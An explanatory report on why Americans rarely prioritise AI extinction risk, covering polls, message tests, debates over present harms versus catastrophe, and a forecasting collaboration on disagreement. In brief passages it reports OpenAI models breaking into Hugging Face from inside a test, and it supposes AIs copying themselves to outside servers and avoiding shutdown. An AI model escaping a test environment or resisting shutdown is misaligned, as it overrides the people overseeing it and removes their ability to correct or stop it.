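The largest survey of what Americans fear about AI comes from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. For its Anthropic Public Record series, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. YouGov drew a separate sample for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, then weighted the results to match the population. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points.

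Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Job loss came first at 64 percent, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56 percent and misinformation at 52 percent. Respondents didn't have to choose between harms and could report worry about all 20.

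In Anthropic's summary, the item nearest to extinction is AI "going rogue", which worried fewer respondents than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. Only three of the harms worried most respondents, but every harm worried at least a quarter of them, so the share worried about AI going rogue must be between 25 and 50 percent. However, "going rogue" also covers accidents much smaller than the death of everyone. In a separate study, Anthropic interviewed users of its own model, Claude, and 6.7 percent raised existential risk.

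The survey came before summer 2026, when AI systems did go rogue in a small way. But when Quinnipiac University pollsters made people choose that September, more still chose misuse than autonomous agents, by 52 percent to 33 percent, or 61 to 39 among those who picked a side. The choice was about who does the harm, not how bad it is, so the 52 percent could include people who fear extinction through misuse.

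### Why do so few believers make it a priority?

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

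But people readily fear harms that haven't reached them. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62 percent of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, while only 22 percent of workers were very or fairly worried about their current job. Anthropic found a similar pattern among people who worried about cognitive dependency. About a fifth of them said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Both fears have a precedent, since machines have replaced workers before and people already feel dependent on their phones. People may fear a danger more because it is familiar than because it has affected them, and extinction caused by AI would have no precedent.

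People may also put immediate problems such as rent ahead of AI because they think extinction is decades away. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 22 percent of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9 percent thought so for the next 10 years. So more than half of those who took the danger seriously, 13 out of 22, put it more than a decade away. But this can't be the whole explanation. The 9 percent who thought it could happen within ten years outnumber the 6 percent who ranked AI highly in 2026, and most of that 6 percent didn't call extinction likely. Unless near-term fear has fallen sharply since 2023, many people who expect extinction soon also leave AI off their list.

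The cost of living surely affects how AI ranks among people's concerns. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange describes, 49 percent of Americans said their household finances had got worse since January 2025, and Khatib reports that energy prices rose 20.4 percent in a year. In Christopher Wlezien's model, price rises like these push every other issue down. But AI also ranked low in the five-country survey of June 2025, before the war with Iran drove up fuel prices, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite an American survey from 2019 with a similar result. Voters also care about problems other than living costs. In Lange's figures, 26 percent called democratic norms the top issue for their vote, twice the share for immigration. Cheaper petrol would therefore probably raise AI's ranking less than one might expect.

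People might also leave extinction off the list because they feel powerless to prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe research in which participants saw AI as something that happens to them. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may dwell more on job loss because they can do something about it, such as retraining. This is plausible, but neither team compared people who feel powerless about extinction with people who don't. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran also complicate the idea. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected that fear with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

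The belief that AI could end humanity may be shallow. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to worry than expecting extinction was. Shallow belief would also explain why, in The Argument's poll, believers were hardly more likely than anyone else to rank AI high among problems. Still, people who thought extinction more likely within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause on some AI research. The belief seems to affect what people say about AI when asked, but not how much they care about it compared with other issues.

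The least convincing explanation is that people trust somebody else to deal with the problem. In late 2025, only 15 percent of Americans told Anthropic that they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 20 percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts, the highest share for any group. In September 2026, 74 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust all these groups could still assume that someone would step in before everyone died, but if that assumption were common, a majority would probably trust at least one of them.

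The evidence best fits the idea that people don't hold their belief in the risk deeply and see the danger as far off, and that money worries make both matter more. All of this evidence is indirect, so a pollster could learn more by finding people who call extinction likely but don't rank AI highly as a problem, and asking them why.

### Which warnings make people want to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

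They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. One respondent therefore saw 60 messages in all, and each message about 3.3 times. Across the sample, each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. In a simple version of the scoring, a message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score:

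(1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500 = 0.2

A message that people pick equally often as best and worst scores zero. The method stops people from calling everything important, as they can in polls with the weakness of letting voters name as many issues as they like.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also got the most consistent scores, so their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

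Weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people, so the result for them suggests that scale alone doesn't put people off. Perhaps it helps that people know what a bomb does, while someone told that AI could end humanity has to work out how.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result. Reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and people engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these on messages about AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They attribute this to viewers' familiarity with pictures of Hiroshima and to the millions of people who still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

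One theme always comes last in a MaxDiff ranking, so last place doesn't mean that warnings about extinction move nobody. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can drag down its score. The average for mental health would have risen to about zero without a line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality. The respondents only said what would move them, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't check whether anyone signed a petition or ranked AI higher afterwards.

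The study also came eleven months before Coxon's resignation, which showed that a warning about extinction can reach a huge audience. But such attention may fade. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and barely changed after later events such as Britain's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

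Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children, then use the public's anger to push for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that this could fail. A government under pressure over chatbots and teenagers might set an age limit and do nothing more.

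## What are the arguments for putting extinction first, and for putting other problems first?

Campaigners who talk about jobs and children to reduce the risk of catastrophe have already decided that catastrophe matters most. Many people who think about AI disagree. Some would deal first with the harm AI does today, some expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary regulation to cope, and some would rather spend the money on fighting malaria or preventing war. Others refuse to choose between present harms and catastrophe, because the same rules can often address both.

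### Extinction first

The argument starts from the size of the loss. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that AI kills everyone in the next 50 years. With 8 billion people alive, the sum is:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

If AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everybody, the expected number of deaths is about eight million, roughly the population of New York City. This figure is an average over 1,000 imaginary worlds like ours, in which AI kills nobody in 999 and all eight billion or so people in one.

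The philosopher Huw Price defends the principle behind this sum in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. People go ahead with a picnic when there is a one in 1,000 chance of rain, but nobody would board a plane with the same chance of crashing.

Extinction is also irreversible. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and airlines fix it, so later flights are safer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that if superintelligent AI is dangerous, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

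Yet a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from AI doesn't outweigh every ordinary harm. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. At that rate, it will kill 30 million people in 50 years, almost four times the expected deaths from AI. The expected deaths from AI would be higher only if the chance of extinction were above about 1 in 270.

People who put extinction first reply that the chance is far higher than 1 in 1,000. Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10 percent, which implies more than 800 million expected deaths. They also argue that extinction would prevent all future lives. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion of them. If each counts as much as a life today, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million people. This conclusion assumes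 that it is a loss when a possible person is never born, which many people don't believe.

### Unreliable probabilities, and whether anything would help

Nobody can work out the chance of extinction from past cases, because there are none. Someone who says 1 in 1,000 might have said 1 in a million with equal confidence, which would cut the expected deaths from 8 million to 8,000.

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you multiply a trillion lives by even a minute chance that he is honest, the expected benefit outweighs the loss of your wallet, and if you hesitate, he can promise more lives. A rule for making decisions that has you hand over the wallet must be flawed. This is a serious objection to any case for putting extinction first that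 rests on a minute probability and an astronomical number of future people. It is much weaker against someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. Experts' forecasts include both minute probabilities and ones as high as 10 percent.

We also can't decide where to spend money from expected deaths alone, because some dangers are easier to reduce than others. Charity evaluators estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion would save around 200,000 lives if the programmes could use that much at the same cost per life. To do as much good for people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to remove the following share of the risk.

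| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 0.025 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 2.5 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | More than all of it |

Nobody knows how much of the extinction risk from AI a billion dollars would remove. Safety research could add to the danger if it sped up AI development by making AI more useful. A person can therefore accept the argument about how much extinction would destroy and still give to malaria charities.

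Some critics think that no special effort is needed, because humanity will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. People would have to build it, give it control of its own power supply and chips, automate the economy, let it near weapons and then fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on the later opportunities, since a system that outsmarts them at planning and persuasion could get resources without their consent. They accept that the earlier opportunities matter, and note that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development can be read as an attempt to use one. But using these opportunities also takes special effort, because somebody has to decide when to stop and persuade competing companies to do it.

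Another version of the argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, which we already have good reasons to tackle. But someone has to study catastrophes to find out which failings could lead to them. Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral, since Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

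### Present harms first

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm had marked them as high risk. Many fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Investigative journalists helped expose it (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*).

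The case has the features that advocates of this position care about. The harm has already happened, so nobody has to estimate its probability. The victims can be identified and can claim compensation. Officials can stop using the algorithm, and a year later an auditor can check whether the false accusations have stopped. Nobody could check in the same way whether a measure against extinction had worked.

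Swoboda and colleagues collect statements from several advocates of putting other problems first. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants to focus on known problems, such as biased training data and the erosion of privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, distrusts warnings from people who have invested heavily in AI companies. An essay in Undark, an American science magazine, suggests that executives have a motive for such warnings, because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than fixing the harm their products already do. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't show that the threat isn't real.

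Another objection is about who sets the priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that extinction mostly worries wealthy people in the global North. It points to Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were doing damage before today's chatbots existed.

Familiar harms can also become very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five types stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. But these figures are weak evidence about extinction, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, one eight-thousandth of humanity,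 or $100 billion in losses. The five also included dangerous capabilities and weapons, which supports the case for putting extinction first.

The case for putting present harms first is weakest where it assumes that a certain problem should take priority over an uncertain one. A town council that is sure about its potholes and unsure about a flood may still be right to repair the flood wall before the road, depending on how likely the flood is. Much of the disagreement over priorities is likewise about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Presumably, Mitchell would rank extinction higher if she came to believe that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, and Hubinger would rank it lower if he came to believe that the chance was one in a billion.

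### A technology that spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that writes code. Individuals start using the products for simple jobs, and people and organisations rearrange what they do around the technology only later. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a laboratory breakthrough can take decades to transform the economy.

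Electrification followed this pattern. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work. However capable the model is, a hospital that buys a diagnostic AI today has to settle who is liable for its mistakes, retrain staff and connect old record systems.

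If AI spreads this slowly, governments have time to see problems and correct them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing and prepare for catastrophes through resilience, meaning defences that work whatever the source of the attack. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from AIs, criminal gangs and software bugs. They reject "superintelligence" in its usual sense as incoherent, and they think people choose the wrong safeguards when they imagine AI as humanlike.

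Narayanan and Kapoor oppose reorganising policy around a superintelligence they don't expect. A legal scholar who reviewed their essay for Jotwell notes that it isn't an argument against laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs, since those harms are already here.

Critics disagree about what "normal" covers in *AI as Normal Technology*. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain why people read it, but it isn't evidence against its claims.

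A more serious problem is that a dangerous system can do harm without being widely adopted. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 from inside a test, without any customer having to adopt them first. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories wouldn't slow an AI that acts from the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people noticed the break-in and stopped it, much as they deal with human hackers. The disagreement then depends on whether a company could build a system so capable that ordinary defences fail before anyone has time to strengthen them. Progress in AI over the past few years makes this harder to dismiss, though it hasn't yet produced such a system. In June 2026, the month before the break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

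### War, climate change, disease and poverty first

Some people think no risk from AI should be the top priority. Blake Richards and three other researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that making extinction from AI a global priority would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. These dangers don't depend on an invention that may never come. Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, and people can describe how a war with them could start. Other problems, such as malaria, have known death tolls and cheap remedies.

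The best reply is that an extra dollar or expert may achieve more on a problem few people work on than in a crowded field, even if the neglected problem is smaller. Armies, ministries and treaties already deal with war, and governments have negotiated over the climate for decades. This reply gets weaker as more money goes into AI safety.

The problems also overlap. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so a person whose first concern is pandemics has a reason to care about AI safety. But AI could also speed up the search for a malaria vaccine. A doctor who expects that might think a pause in AI development would lead to more deaths, and so might oppose the policy that people worried about extinction want most.

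### The same rules for both

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement did not call for putting extinction first. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with the statement. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks from AI.

One rule can often serve both priorities. Suppose a law requires a company to give outside auditors access to its model and to report serious incidents. The auditors can test whether the model rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group more often, and whether it tries to escape from a test environment. A whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports either problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analyzed 3,555 papers and found several research problems shared by AI safety, the field most concerned with catastrophe, and AI ethics, the field most concerned with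 injustice and present harm.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who wrote with whom in 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

The two camps can share some rules and still have conflicting priorities. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which helps with present harms but may do nothing about an AI that pursues its own goals. The two camps can also want opposite things. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, outsiders can examine it for bias and small firms can compete, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to help people make weapons.

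### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price quotes them in *Big bang, low bar* as an example of ignoring his principle. But the editors also made a factual claim that, unlike most of this debate, can be tested: that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms.

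Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in total and nobody taking part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

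People then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how much impact they would have. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with those who read none.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
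| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

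A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all were false, three or four would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, so the researchers adjusted the P values upward.

If extinction headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose slightly or hardly moved. The other fell by 0.42 in May, which just missed the threshold for statistical significance. That fall didn't reappear in June, in a larger experiment that Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to repeat the earlier ones. The June result doesn't rule out a small distraction effect. The rise of 0.11 had a P value of 0.45 before adjustment, which implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true effect could be a fall of nearly 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, though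 a large fall is unlikely.

In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. Narayanan wrote when the paper came out that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

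The experiments have limits. People answered straight after reading a few headlines, whereas someone who follows the news may read such stories for years. The participants came from a paid survey site and didn't represent either country. They could also rate every danger highly, as in polls that let voters name any number of issues, so the three main questions didn't measure what people would give up. And because the comparison group read nothing, nobody had to miss one story to read another, and the experiments couldn't detect whether stories about extinction distract people from other problems. A reader with ten minutes for the news may read about extinction instead of a biased hiring system, and never learn that the system exists.

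### What the press covers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against the claim that attention to extinction risk distracts individuals from other problems, but they don't show how it affects news coverage, funding or regulators' attention.

Allaham and colleagues collected English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 and found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described at least one negative effect of AI. An article could count in several categories.

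| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (including jobs and political deception) | 50.6 percent |
| Legal and rights-related (including privacy and bias) | 32.9 percent |
| Cognitive (including over-reliance) | 14.2 percent |
| Content safety (including child abuse material) | 8.3 percent |
| Existential | 7.2 percent |
| Environmental | 1.9 percent |

A language model sorted the articles, and it put about 15 percent of the 1,060 summaries checked into a plainly wrong category. The sample also left out most of the articles the team had found, because of paywalls and missing pages. But errors of that size would be very unlikely to hide a heavy focus on extinction in the press. Another study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also found that news outlets emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks.

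Coverage did go through a more apocalyptic phase. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes early 2023 as a time when dystopian stories far outnumbered utopian ones, and quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos on the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Diakopoulos later worked on the count of 16,312 articles. The findings from that count are compatible with Freethink's description, because a story about chatbots wrecking democracy is dystopian without being about extinction, and an average over almost three years can hide a few months of more apocalyptic coverage. To show that this coverage distracted from other problems, someone would have to find that reports on bias or privacy became rarer during those months than they would otherwise have been.

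### Where the money goes

Funding for work on catastrophic risk is growing fast. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is more than doubling its donations in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported a running total of $89 million for reducing AI risk at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. But apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have supported this work for years. The bulletin reports few donors who had recently taken up the cause, which makes it less likely that the money used to go to AI ethics.

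Ethics funding doesn't seem to have disappeared either. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, counts half a billion dollars from ten foundations and says the field has never had more. He writes for a company that helps people find grants, so he has a reason to sound optimistic. His total also includes $40 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so the same money can count as "ethics" in one list and "safety" in another. Neither source can show how much ethics groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

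### What lawmakers spend their time on

American states have passed far more laws about AI's present harms than about catastrophe. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new state AI laws in 2025, 67 of them on deepfakes. California and New York passed the prominent laws on the most advanced models. By 1 July 2026, states had enacted another 109, including 14 on companion chatbots (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Illinois then became the third state with a law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

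The number of laws is a crude measure, since one hard-fought bill on advanced models can take up more of a legislature's time than ten on deepfakes. But lawmakers' reports show the same pattern. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 percent of the reports, and AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes came up in none. That danger came up in 48 percent of the papers in the research literature used for comparison.

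Brennen describes the near-total collapse of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado heavily cut back the one it had passed in 2024. Concern about extinction is unlikely to be the cause, although people who worry that it distracts from present harms would expect this kind of decline. States turned to other present harms, with rules on chatbots, data centres and consumer protection, rather than a wave of rules about catastrophe. Brennen thinks pressure from the Trump administration influenced the shift.

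The claim that extinction distracts from other problems is more plausible where time is very short. The six Senate hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony in total, so time spent on extinction there left less for everything else. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 also emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. But that defence works only if someone else deals with the local problems.

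## Why do informed people who share the same evidence still disagree?

Well-informed people give estimates of the extinction risk from AI that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In the spring of 2023, researchers had 22 of them argue about it for eight weeks. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Every sceptic gave a lower figure than anyone in the worried group.

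Each group could explain the other's arguments. They seem to have disagreed mainly because they started from very different priors, which reflected broader views about how the world changes. They also disagreed about what some new evidence would mean.

### An eight-week argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about subjects such as AI progress, ran the project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

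The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. For the "concerned" group, the researchers wanted 11 people who would put the risk above 10 percent. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

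Everyone used the same definition of existential catastrophe, which was extinction or a collapse that kept either the world's population below 1 million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The definition leaves out some outcomes that philosophers call existential, such as a permanent dictatorship.

The participants debated on an online forum and met in pairs, one from each side, for a video call every two weeks. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

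| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent | 0.0001 to 2 percent |
| Concerned | 25 percent | 20 percent | 2.4 to 55 percent |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

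This project makes it much less likely that these 11 superforecasters were unconvinced because they hadn't absorbed the case for worry, as some readers of the 2022 tournament had suspected. The institute gave them a reading list that Open Philanthropy had recommended and arranged question sessions with AI risk experts. In a survey at the end, their summaries of the concerned side's best arguments closely matched what that side wrote about itself.

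Still, we can't infer from this result how an ordinary doubter would respond to 80 hours of argument. The sceptics had already kept their estimates low through one tournament designed to encourage persuasion, so the researchers had picked people who were hard to persuade. The researchers had also chosen the two groups because their estimates were far apart, so neither median represents forecasters or AI experts in general.

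Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 percent described some shift, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Few abandoned their original theory.

### The same evidence and two priors

Suppose that a concerned participant at 20 percent and a sceptic at 0.12 percent both read about an AI that secretly copied itself to an outside server. They agree that such an incident is five times more probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies their odds by 5:

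concerned: 1/4 × 5 = 5/4, or about 56 percent

sceptic: 1/832 × 5 = 5/832, or about 0.6 percent

The concerned participant now thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, and the sceptic still thinks it very unlikely. Neither has made a mistake or ignored anything. If more incidents occur, each adding new information of the same strength, their estimates change as follows.

| Incidents | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
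|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 0.12 percent | 20 |
| 1 | 56 percent | 0.6 percent | 55 |
| 2 | 86 percent | 2.9 percent | 83 |
| 3 | 97 percent | 13 percent | 84 |
| 4 | 99 percent | 43 percent | 56 |

An observer would think the first three incidents were making the sceptic and the concerned participant disagree more, although the two agree completely about what each incident means. To raise the sceptic's estimate to 20 percent in one step, the evidence would have to be about 208 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The same evidence would raise the concerned participant's estimate to 98 percent.

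Reassuring evidence narrows the gap instead. If both see something five times more probable in a world where AI turns out safe than in one where it doesn't, the concerned participant's estimate falls to about 5 percent and the sceptic's to 0.02 percent, leaving them less than 5 points apart.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must end up with the same estimate if they start with the same prior, know each other's current estimates and know each other to be rational. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is doubtful whether people have identical priors in practice. The participants in the 2023 project knew each other's estimates and still disagreed, so they did not meet at least one of Aumann's conditions, most obviously the shared prior.

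In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that policy debates assume these risks are big enough to matter, but that participants hardly ever state their prior, the belief they start from. Two officials may therefore argue for an hour about a new test result when their disagreement comes from what each believed before the test.

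A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence someone has. One concerned participant called their estimate a very rough back-of-the-envelope calculation. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and that it won't. Someone with weak evidence both ways should change their mind more easily than someone with strong evidence both ways, even if both say 20 percent.

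### The search for a question that would settle it

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes answering each. They then chose four to think about for about an hour each. All the questions would have an answer by 2030, except one about economic growth by 2070.

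For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will go up to 28 percent. Her estimate if it doesn't follows from the other numbers, since the two possibilities must average out to what she believes today:

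0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20

So a "no" would lower her estimate to 15.7 percent. This is a fairly good crux for Alice because both answers are reasonably likely and either would change her estimate. A question about an alien landing might change it much more, but would score badly because she already knows the answer.

The same rule limits how much the sceptics could expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't believe there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will later put it at 1 percent or higher, because then their estimate today should already be above 0.1 percent.

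Several popular subjects of debate were poor cruxes. For the median person on both sides, it made no difference to their view of the risk whether American economic growth averaged 4 percent a year to 2030, or whether the government required tests of AI systems before release. The most useful question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

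Even that question wouldn't help much. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael, who were 22.7 points apart.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20 percent | 22.9 percent | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22 percent | 30.5 percent | 30.3 |
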